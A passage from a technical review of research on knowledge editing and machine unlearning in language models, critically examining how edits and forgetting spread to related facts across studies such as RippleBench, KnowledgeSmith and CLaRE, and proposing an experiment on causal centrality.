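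Forgetting carried over well to paraphrases, but much less to questions that depend on the forgotten fact. After gradient ascent with retention made the model forget Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, it was just as likely as before to choose the US dollar as the currency of her country. It may have memorised that answer, or unlearning may have left the country intact in the middle layers, as Guo and colleagues found when edits changed only the readout. The gaps of about 6 points in the table are hard to distinguish from noise, since there are only about 85 two-step questions for the 33 forgotten facts.

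Most methods also did more damage to facts that shared an answer with the forgotten fact than to other facts. When gradient ascent with retention made the model forget that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the probability that the model chose Los Angeles as the singer Jamie Grace's birthplace fell from 0.56 to 0.26. The gradient formula in the previous section predicts this, because two questions with the same right answer tend to have similar error signals.

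### How KLUE chooses neurons

KLUE tries to prevent this by updating only neurons that help with the particular question. It first scores each neuron *i* by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability, and takes the highest value over the tokens ℓ of the question:

$$A_i(q,a)=\max_{\ell}\left[h_i^{\ell}\,\frac{\partial P(a\mid q)}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right]$$

At a single token, this is the attribution-patching estimate of how far the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. But a neuron that raises the probability of "U.S.A." whatever the question would also score highly. KLUE therefore pairs the same answer with five unrelated questions and subtracts 10 times the average of the neuron's positive scores on those pairs from its original score. It then applies gradient ascent with retention to the top 5% of feed-forward neurons, and stops training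 on each question once the model has forgotten it.

The two-step gap fell from 16.3 points to 2.5 without the subtraction, and to 7.0 when KLUE updated all neurons instead of a selection. Choosing 5% of the neurons at random also worked worse than choosing them by score. The choice of neurons therefore matters here, but it need not be precise. Updating the top half gave an overall score of 68.8, compared with 69.8 for the top 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that leaving out irrelevant neurons matters more than including all the relevant ones.

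KLUE's advantage over gradient ascent with retention grew with the number of facts to forget. With 1% of the questions in the forget set, KLUE scored 68.0 overall and gradient ascent with retention scored 67.3. With 10%, the scores were 67.3 and 60.4. KLUE's advantage on two-step questions varied between models. In the larger Gemma-2 9B, KLUE's gap was 21.0 points and the next best method's was 10.9. In Llama-3.2 3B, KLUE and DPO with refusals both had a gap of 8.0.

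No method produced a positive gap on three-step questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural wording of questions such as "What is the highest point on the continent where Barack Obama holds citizenship?" But if KLUE had removed the country itself, the model should have failed the three-step questions along with the two-step ones, unless it could not answer them in the first place. The score cannot be used to check this, because it depends only on the difference between two accuracies.

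### Two standards that conflict

In one of FaithUn's examples, a model must forget that Elizabeth II is the mother of Charles III but remember that she is the mother of Prince Andrew. KLUE passes because it only slightly lowers the probability the model assigns to Elizabeth II as Andrew's mother, from 0.485 to 0.432. But anyone who knows that Charles and Andrew are brothers can infer the forgotten fact from the remembered one. Deep unlearning would require the model to forget either who Andrew's mother is or that the two are brothers, and FaithUn would count forgetting Andrew's mother as damage.

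The same conflict arises with Hillary Clinton's father, Hugh Rodham, because the benchmark requires the model to remember him as the father of her brother Tony. Tom Cruise and Andy Warhol pose no such conflict, since knowing one man's citizenship doesn't help to derive the other's. FaithUn could remove the conflict by treating two facts as connected whenever one helps to derive the other, but it would then need inference rules as well as triples.

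### The ripple curve

Both approaches need explicit relations between facts. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use similarity in meaning instead, which lets them test far more knowledge. Let *U*(*θ*, *c*) be the accuracy of a model with weights *θ* on questions about concept *c*, and let *θ′* be its weights after unlearning. The loss on a concept *c′*, and the average loss at distance *x* from the unlearned concept *c*, are

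$$\Delta(c')=U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c'),\qquad R_c(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(c')\,\big|\,d(c,c')=x\big].$$

Plotting *R_c*(*x*) against *x* gives the ripple curve. If the original model answers 70% of questions at distance 50 correctly and the unlearned model answers 64%, the curve is at 6 points there. Rinberg and colleagues build the test in four stages:

1. A language model assigns each question in an existing unlearning test to a topic.
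2. A search system ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to that topic, and the rank serves as the distance.
3. A language model extracts facts from each article, and another turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the difference in accuracy at each distance gives the curve.

They applied this to WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for biological knowledge that could be misused. The questions yielded 584 seed topics, and retrieving about 1,000 neighbours for each gave 70,706 topics and 352,961 distinct questions. For influenza B virus, the ten nearest articles include other flu viruses, and those between ranks 50 and 100 include rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between ranks 250 and 500. Unrelated articles, such as one on the database software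 Berkeley DB, appear beyond rank 500.

The main experiment compared eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned models released by an earlier project. GradDiff raises the loss on material to forget while keeping it low on material to retain. RMU+LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. RepNoise makes the activations produced by hazardous text resemble random noise, and RR redirects those activations towards unrelated representations. PB&J also changes activations, by projecting them. ELM trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the domain, and TAR trains it to resist attempts to restore the knowledge.

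All eight unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the nearest topics. At distance 1, GradDiff and TAR reduced it by more than 25% relative to the original model, while RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J reduced it less. Accuracy generally rose with distance but was still below the original model's past distance 50. At far distances, RR and PB&J were close to the original model, but TAR and GradDiff still had large losses. Rinberg and colleagues plot the accuracies at distances 1, 50 and 500 without listing the values, so a more exact comparison is difficult.

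Methods that caused larger losses near the target also tended to cause larger losses far from it, and the curves of loss against distance differed more in level than in shape. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage that has little to do with biology. Suppose one method lowers scores by 30 points on topics near the target and 20 on unrelated topics, while another lowers them by 12 and 2. The difference is 10 points for both, so they are equally selective by this measure, although the first is much more destructive. A large loss at every distance is therefore weak evidence that forgetting has spread outwards from the target.

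The curve also depends on when training stops. Over eight checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, whereas ELM's and GradDiff's fell sharply and then partly recovered.

### The gap next to the original questions

Unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on generated questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that forgetting is often confined to particular examples and that WMDP scores overstate how much the models forget. They suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of changing the underlying concepts. *Erase or Hide?* describes a similar failure, in which unlearning adds a negative influence that hides knowledge without removing it, and tests for this by retraining the model. Another suggested cause of the gap in scores is that some topics seem close only because they share an ambiguous word, such as "mole", which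 means one thing in chemistry and another in zoology.

But the two sets of questions also come from different sources. The original questions are from an existing specialist test, while a language model wrote the others from Wikipedia articles, which may cover better-known facts. The dataset includes 2,466 generated questions about the seed topics themselves. If unlearned models also do well on these, the gap comes more from the kind of question than from the distance. The gap also shrinks substantially when the horizontal axis shows cosine distance instead of rank, because ranking stretches out small differences between the nearest articles.

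To check the pipeline, Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to do four tasks. The tasks used easy questions from the biology dataset and a second set built the same way from 100 school topics. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | School topics | Easy biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the topic closer to the seed | 43.1 | 61.7 |
| Answer a question with the facts shown | 71.0 | 75.8 |
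| Answer a question without them | 46.3 | 47.6 |
| Match an article to its topic | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| Match a question to its topic | 84.6 | 95.8 |

The generated questions seem sound, since the facts shown helped people answer them. The distances are less precise. When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, workers chose the closer one 85–97% of the time, but when both were far away they did no better than chance. The curve can therefore be used to compare broad bands, such as the first ten articles and those beyond 500, but not small differences in rank.

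Rinberg and colleagues argue, based on these checks, that the way the benchmark was built did not cause the gap, because question quality did not decline with distance. But they compared quality only among generated questions, and the gap is between generated questions and the original ones.

The correct option is C in 44.1% of the generated questions and A in only 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues reason that this imbalance doesn't affect differences between models, since the models being compared answer the same questions. But it could if unlearning changes which letter a model tends to choose when guessing. A model that always chose C would score 44% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing, which would hide some of its forgetting.

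### Does the curve belong to the method?

A later version of RippleBench repeated part of the experiment on other models. ELM's curves were almost the same for Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the base model. If so, developers could measure a method's spread once and expect similar results on other models.

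The evidence for this is strongest for ELM. RMU was the only other method tested on more than one model (Llama and Zephyr), and the other six of the eight methods were tested only on Llama. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the ELM comparison covers three independently trained base models. Every comparison used the same biology questions, and the curves might look different for another subject.

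*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared models with six different training histories and found that unlearning lowered the probability of only the targeted wording in four of them. In the other two, paraphrases also became less probable. This spread to paraphrases is much narrower than the spread RippleBench measures, but it depended on the model's training history. Two models could therefore have similar average curves and still differ in which individual facts they lose.

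### Similar topics and dependent facts

The same similarity rank can mean different degrees of relatedness for different topics. Influenza has many articles, so the 400th-ranked article may still be closely related to it, but for a subject with few articles, the 50th may already be off-topic. One article can also be a neighbour of several seed topics. It might rank third for one hazardous topic and 700th for another, and any loss on it then appears at both distances. Each question counts at nearly eight distances on average, although the models had unlearned the whole domain at once.

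Counting the same article at several distances can make unlearning appear to spread further than it does. Suppose that unlearning lowers scores by 20 points on articles very close to any seed topic and has no effect elsewhere. If one in ten articles at rank 700 is very close to some other seed, the curve shows a 2-point loss at rank 700. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler average. Repeated articles seem unlikely to explain all of the loss from TAR and GradDiff, because that loss remained large at every distance.

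If a model does worse on questions about allergies after unlearning virology, it may have relied on the removed knowledge to answer them, or unlearning may have damaged weights that both subjects share. Similarity doesn't distinguish these two causes either, and RippleBench would record the same loss in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to suppress the virology representations in the original model, without changing its weights, and see whether its answers about allergies change.

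Rinberg and colleagues say an ideal curve would show a large loss near the target and a small one far away, but they deliberately leave the rest of its shape open. How much the model should lose in between depends on why someone wants the knowledge removed. Removing a private fact and its paraphrases may be enough to keep a model from volunteering it. To stop a determined user from reconstructing the fact, unlearning must also remove the facts that imply it, even if they are harmless on their own. A similarity ranking is a poor guide to which facts those are. An article about another pair of fictional siblings might rank close to one about Ron and Ginny Weasley, but forgetting it would not hide that Ron and Ginny are related.

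## Does changing a more central fact cause wider changes?

A change to a fact that many other answers depend on should affect more answers than a change to an isolated one. Testing this would require measuring how central each fact is inside the model and then editing central and peripheral facts. None of the studies below did both, but three come close. They compare facts at different levels of a hierarchy, subjects with many or few facts attached, and training data with or without facts that follow from others.

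### Roots and leaves

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models update general and specific knowledge differently. They chose one fact from each of four subjects, such as the year scientists discovered the DNA double helix (biology) and the year of the Declaration of Independence (history). They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to organise knowledge around each fact into broad "root" concepts, "intermediate" subtopics and specific "leaf" items.

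The team tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training samples at each level. Their version of unlearning also taught the model a replacement answer, so it was closer to editing than to deletion.

They define two measures of spread. Let *Q* be a set of questions related to the changed item, and let *θ* and *θ′* be the weights before and after the change. The collateral change ratio (CCR) measures over-spreading, and residual retention (RR) measures under-spreading:

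$$CCR=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad RR=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{\theta'}(x)=\hat y_{\theta}(x)\big]$$

Here *d* is a distance between the model's answers before and after, and *ŷ* is its chosen answer. For example, if *d* is 1 when the answer changes and 0 otherwise, then CCR is 30% and RR is 70% when 3 out of 10 related answers change. These measures don't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

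However, the plotted results use substitutes for CCR and RR. Luo and colleagues replace CCR with 100% minus the model's accuracy on multi-step questions, and RR with the accuracy itself. A question that the model answered wrongly both before and after an edit therefore counts as collateral change. So does a question whose answer should have changed but didn't, even though in that case the edit spread too little.

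They plot the results by level but don't list the values. CCR lies between about 18% and 28% and RR between about 72% and 82%, so the levels differ by at most 10 percentage points. Both ranges imply that the models answered 72–82% of the multi-step questions correctly, although their accuracy in most other tests on the edited subjects was below 35%. One possible explanation is that the two measures were swapped.

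### Do the levels differ?

The paper contradicts itself about which edits spread furthest. The introduction says that editing over-spreads "especially at higher nodes", but the results section says "especially in lower hierarchy levels". The text also claims that edits to leaves can reach near-perfect accuracy. But in the accompanying plot for Llama 3 models, accuracy is between 20% and 23.5% at all three levels, below the 25% expected from random guessing on these four-option questions.

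The levels are also a doubtful measure of centrality. They reflect how general GPT-4o judged a piece of knowledge to be, and a model may answer a specific question without using the general concept above it. The assignment is also inconsistent. An appendix lists "When was the DNA double helix discovered?" as a root question, but a diagram uses almost the same question as an example of a leaf.

The appendices list accuracies for every model, so the levels can be compared directly. The table below gives averages calculated from those figures, in percent. The first two columns cover all 13 models. The third covers general-knowledge questions from other subjects and leaves out five models whose accuracy fell to about chance whichever level was edited. The last column gives results for MEND, averaged over subjects and numbers of samples.

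| Edited level | Edited subject, 1 sample | Edited subject, 1,000 samples | Other subjects, 1,000 samples | Edited subject, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 24.0 | 27.4 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Intermediate | 22.6 | 28.0 | 64.4 | 25.9 |
| Leaf | 25.1 | 25.3 | 60.9 | 35.0 |

The AlphaEdit scores on the edited subject show no stable order. Leaves did best with one sample and worst with 1,000. Each score is a multiple of 1/24, so it presumably comes from 24 questions. The standard error for a single model and subject would then be about 9 percentage points.

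Broken models also raise some of the averages, because a model that no longer understands the questions can score twice as high as a working one. After larger edits, Gemma and Mistral models often scored about 46% on biology and history, 54% on economics and 58% on physics, but about 23% on other subjects, which is close to chance. Exactly the same scores recur in different models, as they would if the models always chose the same letter.

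The tables show other signs of errors. The accuracies after editing with 10,000 samples are identical to those with 1,000 for every model. For the Gemma and Mistral models, the editing and unlearning tables are also almost identical, which would be very unlikely for two different methods.

The MEND results are more consistent. Leaf edits scored higher than root edits in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and number of samples. This suggests that specific facts are easier to change, although 35% is well short of near-perfect. But the results don't show whether root edits spread further, because the table gives only one accuracy for each level.

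Accuracy on other subjects is better evidence of spread, and the leaf edits reduced it most. However, the leaf edits may also have been larger, which could explain the difference between levels. In a separate analysis of Llama 3, Luo and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the model's representations, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 samples, the history edits moved them by 0.13 at the root and 0.97 at the leaf. The physics edits moved them by 0.16 at the root, 1.00 at the intermediate level and 0.99 at the leaf. The intermediate and leaf physics edits also reduced Llama 3 8B to chance on other subjects, while the root edit left its accuracy at 63%.

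Luo and colleagues provide some separate support for the broader finding that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. On open-ended questions, they found over-spreading in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. They found under-forgetting in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning. These figures compare the two methods, not facts of different centrality.

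### Subjects with many facts

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* by controlling everything their models learned. They generated artificial knowledge graphs with 200 entities and 50 relations. In one kind of graph, every pair of entities was equally likely to be connected, so most entities had a similar number of connections (their degree). In the other, a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in many real networks.

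The researchers gave each entity and relation five names and wrote each fact as three tokens for its subject, relation and object. They trained GPT-2 models with 6, 12 or 24 layers on 20% of the possible wordings. The models answered about 99% of all the wordings correctly, so they had learned which names were equivalent.

The team used ROME to replace one fact's object with a new entity and tested the other facts. For facts that shared a subject or a relation with the edited fact, the table gives the percentage that stayed correct. "Correction" is the average size of the edit's change to the edited layer's output. The last column is the rank correlation between a subject's degree and the loss of accuracy after an edit to one of its facts. It is 1 if accuracy always falls more for subjects with more connections, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

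| Graph and layers | Same subject, correct | Same relation, correct | Same subject, correction | Same relation, correction | Degree and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 | 57.2 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Even, 12 | 39.6 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 0.32 |
| Even, 24 | 35.9 | 99.1 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 0.33 |
| Uneven, 6 | 47.6 | 99.9 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Uneven, 12 | 24.8 | 99.9 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
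| Uneven, 24 | 16.5 | 99.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 0.94 |

Edits mostly damaged other facts about the same subject, as expected from a key that identifies only the subject. But the size of the correction doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the 24-layer model trained on the uneven graph, facts with the same relation received a correction about 80% as large on average, yet almost all stayed correct.

In the uneven graphs, edits to well-connected subjects reduced accuracy much more than edits to less connected ones. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that editing well-connected subjects causes more extensive side effects. They report no significant correlation for the even graphs, but the p-values in their table are 0.0002 or less, so the weak correlation there is unlikely to be due to chance.

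These correlations may largely reflect how many facts the model knows about each subject. If a model knows 1,000 facts and every edit spoils half of the other facts about its subject, editing a subject with 40 other facts lowers overall accuracy by 2 percentage points, while editing one with 4 lowers it by only 0.2. Accuracy loss would correlate perfectly with degree, even though each fact was equally vulnerable. A better test would compare the share of each subject's other facts that an edit spoils.

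Degree also doesn't measure causal centrality. Apart from alternative names, no fact in the design follows from another, so the models have no obvious reason to use one fact to compute another. Shared weights and representations therefore best explain the damage. If so, an edit can cause wide changes even when no other answer depends on the edited fact.

### Which facts suffer?

Takahashi and colleagues also compared the facts about an edited subject that changed with those that didn't. The clearest difference, found in all six models, was that the facts that changed had relations more similar to the edited one. In the 6-layer model trained on the even graph, the average similarity was 0.59 for facts that changed and 0.49 for those that didn't. In a real model, an edit to Rome's country might therefore be more likely to change the answer about its continent than the answer about its founder.

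The evidence about objects is weaker. The researchers expected a fact to be more vulnerable if the representation of its object had many close neighbours, because a small shift could then produce a different answer. They report that the objects of affected facts had consistently denser surroundings, but the difference was small in most models and reversed in one (0.367 for affected facts and 0.382 for unaffected ones).

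Affected facts also had more "distorted" representations in every model. Distortion is the change in a fact's final representation after the edit, divided by the change in its subject's representation. A fact whose final representation changes more is more likely to get a new answer, so distortion partly measures the damage itself. It also can't predict damage before an edit, because calculating it requires the edited model.

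In five of the six models, edits that changed the subject's representation more also caused more damage, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.71. In the sixth, the correlation was close to zero. If central facts need larger edits than peripheral ones, editing them could cause more damage for that reason alone.

### Facts that follow from others

In the graphs used by Takahashi and colleagues, every change to another fact was unwanted. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, built synthetic data in which some changes were wanted. They trained Pythia models with 31 million parameters on three kinds of data:

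1. Independent facts, with 120,000 subjects and six relations. Each answer was a random choice from 400 options.
2. Correlated facts, with 170,000 subjects. The first two relations had only two possible answers, and the answer to one always determined the answer to the other.
3. Nested facts, with 80,000 subjects. These resemble "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield", where the third fact follows from the other two. The models saw all three facts in training.

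When ROME changed a fact in the correlated data, the new answer was correct every time, and the matching fact changed with it about 90% of the time. Most tests on real models have found much less of this desired spread. In the nested data, the derived fact almost never changed. For example, the model would give Mary's new employer but still place her in Springfield.

The amount of data the models could learn suggests why. To derive where people live, a model needs to store each employer's location only once, which Iofinova and Alistarh estimate would take about 41,000 bits. The independent facts take about 21 million bits, so adding the derived facts should have made little difference. Instead, the number of subjects that a model could learn fell from 120,000 to 80,000. That is close to the 74,000 or so that a model would have room for if it memorised every derived fact separately, counting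 only the information in the answers. Training for five times as long on 120,000 subjects didn't solve the problem.

So the models had probably memorised where Mary lives instead of working it out from her employer. The fact about her employer has greater logical reach than an unrelated fact, but its causal centrality would then be close to zero. Iofinova and Alistarh didn't test this by changing the model's representation of the employer while it answered the question about her home.

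The correlated data also don't show that one fact depended on the other. The two facts have the same subject and always change together, so a model could store them as a single piece of information. An edit to either one would then change both, even though the model wouldn't use one to work out the other.

The link between the correlated facts could also break. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to forget the first relation by giving the same answer for every subject. With full fine-tuning, the model kept almost all of its answers for the second relation, and anyone could use these to recover the forgotten ones. Restricting the update to a low rank, which limits how many independent directions it can have, removed more of the second relation's answers. Changing the attention layers in the first block or the feed-forward layers in the last made the second relation less likely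 to change along with the first.

Forgetting a whole relation also did much more damage than editing one fact. In the model trained on independent facts, accuracy on everything else fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. The change was much larger because it affected 120,000 facts, but the relation wasn't causally central, since its answers were independent of all the others.

These models are tiny and their sentences follow a fixed pattern, so the figures may not apply to large models. But the results show that training data can determine whether a logical connection becomes useful to a model. Training a model on every consequence of a fact may make it less likely to rely on the fact itself.

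### An experiment that could answer the question

A direct test would measure causal centrality first and then edit facts that differ in centrality but are otherwise similar. For example, a model might derive the countries of Turin's landmarks from the city's country but have memorised the countries of Naples's landmarks. If it saw both cities equally often in training, an edit to Turin's country should change more answers than an edit to Naples's. The experiment could have five steps:

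1. Choose several hundred facts that the model recalls reliably under different wordings. For each one, prepare the same number of questions of each kind: answers that follow from the fact, other facts about its subject, the same relation for similar subjects, and unrelated facts.
2. Before editing, estimate *C(f)* for each fact by replacing its representation while the model answers the other questions. As a control, make replacements of the same size that carry irrelevant information.
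3. Pair central facts with peripheral ones that have the same relation and similar frequency, initial confidence and entanglement with other facts.
4. Edit both facts in each pair, starting from the original model each time. Compare edits of equal size that make the new answers about equally probable.
5. Count wanted and unwanted changes separately, and compare them within each pair.

Testing every fact with the same number of questions avoids the problem with degree, because a well-connected subject would no longer have more answers that could become wrong. The questions would also have to be equally difficult, and the model should answer them correctly before the edit.

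Matching for frequency matters because popular facts may have greater logical reach, as Cohen and colleagues expect, and may also be harder to change. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), cited by Iofinova and Alistarh, found that facts seen more often in training were harder to unlearn and that unlearning them did more damage to the model. The experiment would need a model with public training data so that researchers can count how often each fact appears.

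The size of the edit is harder to match, because two equally large weight changes may not be equally effective. With ROME, researchers could multiply each update by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and record how far the changes spread at each strength. They could then compare facts both at the same update size and at the same probability of the new answer. They should also record how far the subject's representation moves, since Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that this distance affects the damage.

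Comparisons should also match facts on entanglement. If the most entangled facts, the hubs in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also have the highest *C(f)*, comparing unmatched pairs couldn't show whether dependence or similarity caused the spread.

Another intervention could distinguish between the two routes. Researchers could edit Turin's country, ask the model which country a landmark in Turin is in, and restore the original representation of Turin's country while the model answers. If the original answer returned, the change had probably spread through that representation. If the new answer remained, the weight change must have affected the answer in another way. This test works best for questions that don't name Turin, since restoring an activation at its name could also undo unrelated changes made there.

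If causal centrality predicts how edits spread, editing central facts should cause more wanted changes than editing their matched partners. It would not necessarily cause more unwanted changes, which could depend mainly on entanglement. If the two groups differed in neither kind of change, the edits might have failed to alter the representations that the model uses for other answers, as in Shi's experiments. Checking those representations after each edit would help show whether the edits had failed in this way or centrality had no effect.

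The experiment would need a large but practical number of facts. Suppose the difference in the percentage of changed answers within a pair has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average difference would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect an effect of 5 points.

Synthetic data would make frequency and logical reach easier to control. Researchers could include every derived answer in the training data for some facts and leave many out for others, so the model would have to derive the missing ones. But small models may not learn to do this, so researchers would have to confirm by intervention that some facts had become more central before comparing the effects of editing them.

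## Can the spread, or a fact's centrality, be read from activations beforehand?

Measuring *C(f)* for several hundred facts would take many thousands of interventions. A score based only on how the unedited model processes each fact would take much less computation, and anyone planning an edit could use it to choose which other facts to protect and test. Several existing scores, none of which measures causal centrality, predict which facts an edit will disturb, although the best published results probably overstate how well.

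### Similar gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts. For facts *x* and *y*, with questions *q* and original answers *a*, it is

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

This is the inner product that governs a small training step, without the lengths of the gradients.

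Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them mainly on the popular entities in RippleEdits. For each answer that should change, they measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the correct new answer and how often that answer appeared in 50 sampled responses. GradSim correlated positively with success (Pearson correlation up to 0.85). The points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters.

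For answers that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability. They take this to confirm that the score is specific to wanted ripples, but it also means that GradSim did not predict damage. This is surprising, because a small training step should do more harm to answers whose gradients are similar to the edited fact's. The reason may be that ROME and MEMIT make large changes that don't simply follow the gradient.

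Qin and colleagues also used GradSim to explain three kinds of failure, using an invented edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original sentence and its negation had very similar gradients.
- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, a model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer was closer to the edit in gradient than the right one.
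- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a bilingual model, edits in Chinese or English carried over poorly to the other language. The similarity between the gradients was close to zero.

The paper associates these failures with low GradSim, but with negation, high similarity produces a wrong answer. GradSim seems to indicate whether an edit will change an answer, which is useful only if one already knows whether the answer should change.

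### Similar activations

The method in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, called CLaRE, needs no gradients. The model reads the prompt for a fact, and the computation stops at the last of the critical layers, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. CLaRE takes the activation there at the last token of the subject, *h*, and compares two facts by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

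The reasoning is that the model has gathered its information about the subject by this layer, but later layers have not yet mixed it with other information.

CLaRE's clearest advantage is storage. For Llama 3 8B, one activation takes about 16 kilobytes, while a full gradient takes 32 gigabytes because it has one number for every weight. Storing the paper's 11,427 facts would take about 190 megabytes with CLaRE and 370 terabytes with GradSim. Compressing the gradients would narrow this difference, but GradSim would still need a backward pass for each fact.

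The paper also reports that CLaRE is 2.74 times as fast, but this figure is doubtful. Nearly every step in its timing table takes about 0.1 seconds, whether it is a forward pass through a model with 1.5 billion or 8 billion parameters or a comparison of two short vectors. These times look like a fixed overhead, in which case the ratio mostly reflects the number of steps.

To test CLaRE, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how the model's response to the other (the control fact) changed. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that restrain the weight change, RECT and PRUNE.

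They used two measures of change, the absolute change in the log-probability of the control fact's original answer and the distance between the model's logits before and after the edit. Logits are the raw scores for every possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities. The table gives the range of rank correlations with each measure across the five editing methods.

| Model | GradSim, log-probability | CLaRE, log-probability | GradSim, logits | CLaRE, logits |
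|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better than GradSim for every combination of model, editing method and measure. The researchers then repeated the logit test with activations from every layer. The last critical layer was always within one percentage point of the best layer, and a layer a third of the way through the model, chosen without causal tracing, was within 1.5 points. The exact layer therefore matters little, and causal tracing helps as little here as it did in choosing where to edit.

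### Do the correlations hold up?

The researchers selected pairs that covered a broad range of logit shifts after AlphaEdit edits, which probably raised the correlations. Most pairs in the full collection have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and the researchers found that edits have little effect on a control fact until the similarity reaches about 0.7.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction *p* of pairs has both high similarity and a large shift, and the other pairs have neither. Within each group, similarity is unrelated to the size of the shift. The rank correlation is then

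$$\rho = 3p(1-p).$$

The correlation is 0.75 if half the pairs are in the high group but 0.14 if only 5% are, even though the score is equally informative about each pair in both cases. A correlation of 0.75 in a balanced sample could therefore come from a score that only sorts pairs into two groups. The selection also affected GradSim's results, so it doesn't by itself explain why CLaRE did better. But correlations for randomly chosen facts would probably be lower than those in the table.

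The paper's own results are also inconsistent. The layer analysis supposedly uses the same pairs, models, editing methods and logit measure as the main comparison. But for Llama 3, its correlations at the last critical layer are 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison. The choice of layer can't explain this gap, because no layer in the analysis exceeds 0.71 for Llama 3. For GPT-J with MEMIT, the correlation is 0.80 in the layer analysis and 0.91 in the main comparison. Even the lower values for Llama 3 are well above GradSim's, so CLaRE would probably still beat GradSim, but by less.

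Both measures also ignore whether a change is right. After an edit that moves Rome to France, the model should place the Colosseum in France but leave Milan in Italy. If the edit shifts both, a score that predicts a large shift for both would do well on this test, even though the change to Milan is damage. The logit measure can even register a change when every probability stays the same. For example, adding 0.1 to each of GPT-2 XL's 50,257 logits would move the logit vector by a distance of about 22.

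*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* describes the score as an indicator of risk and lists pairs with high similarity that it says changed minimally. In one example, an edit made London the capital of Denmark, and the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. Another example is hard to call minimal. When an edit changed the official language of the "Italian Republic" to French, the log-probability of Dutch for the "Dutch Republic" changed by 2.12, which is about an eightfold change in probability if the logarithms are natural.

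The comparison also lacks simple baselines. Takahashi and colleagues found that ROME mostly damages other facts about the edited subject, so checking whether two facts share a subject might predict much of the damage. For ROME, one could also calculate the spread factor before the edit. Unlike cosine similarity, this factor accounts for how keys usually vary.

CLaRE also cannot always distinguish between facts about the same subject. If two prompts start with "Ernest Hemingway" and mention the relation only afterwards, the activation at "Hemingway" is the same for both, so CLaRE gives them a similarity of exactly 1, however different the facts are. Takahashi and colleagues found that facts with relations similar to the edited one were more likely to change, and CLaRE would miss that difference for such prompts.

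### Entangled facts on which little depends

CLaRE's similarity graphs show why entanglement is a poor substitute for causal centrality. The table lists the five most connected facts in each model and, for each fact, the number of other facts with a similarity to it above 0.7.

| GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Winslet's citizenship (1,257) | Spain's head of government (296) | Poland's head of government (89) |
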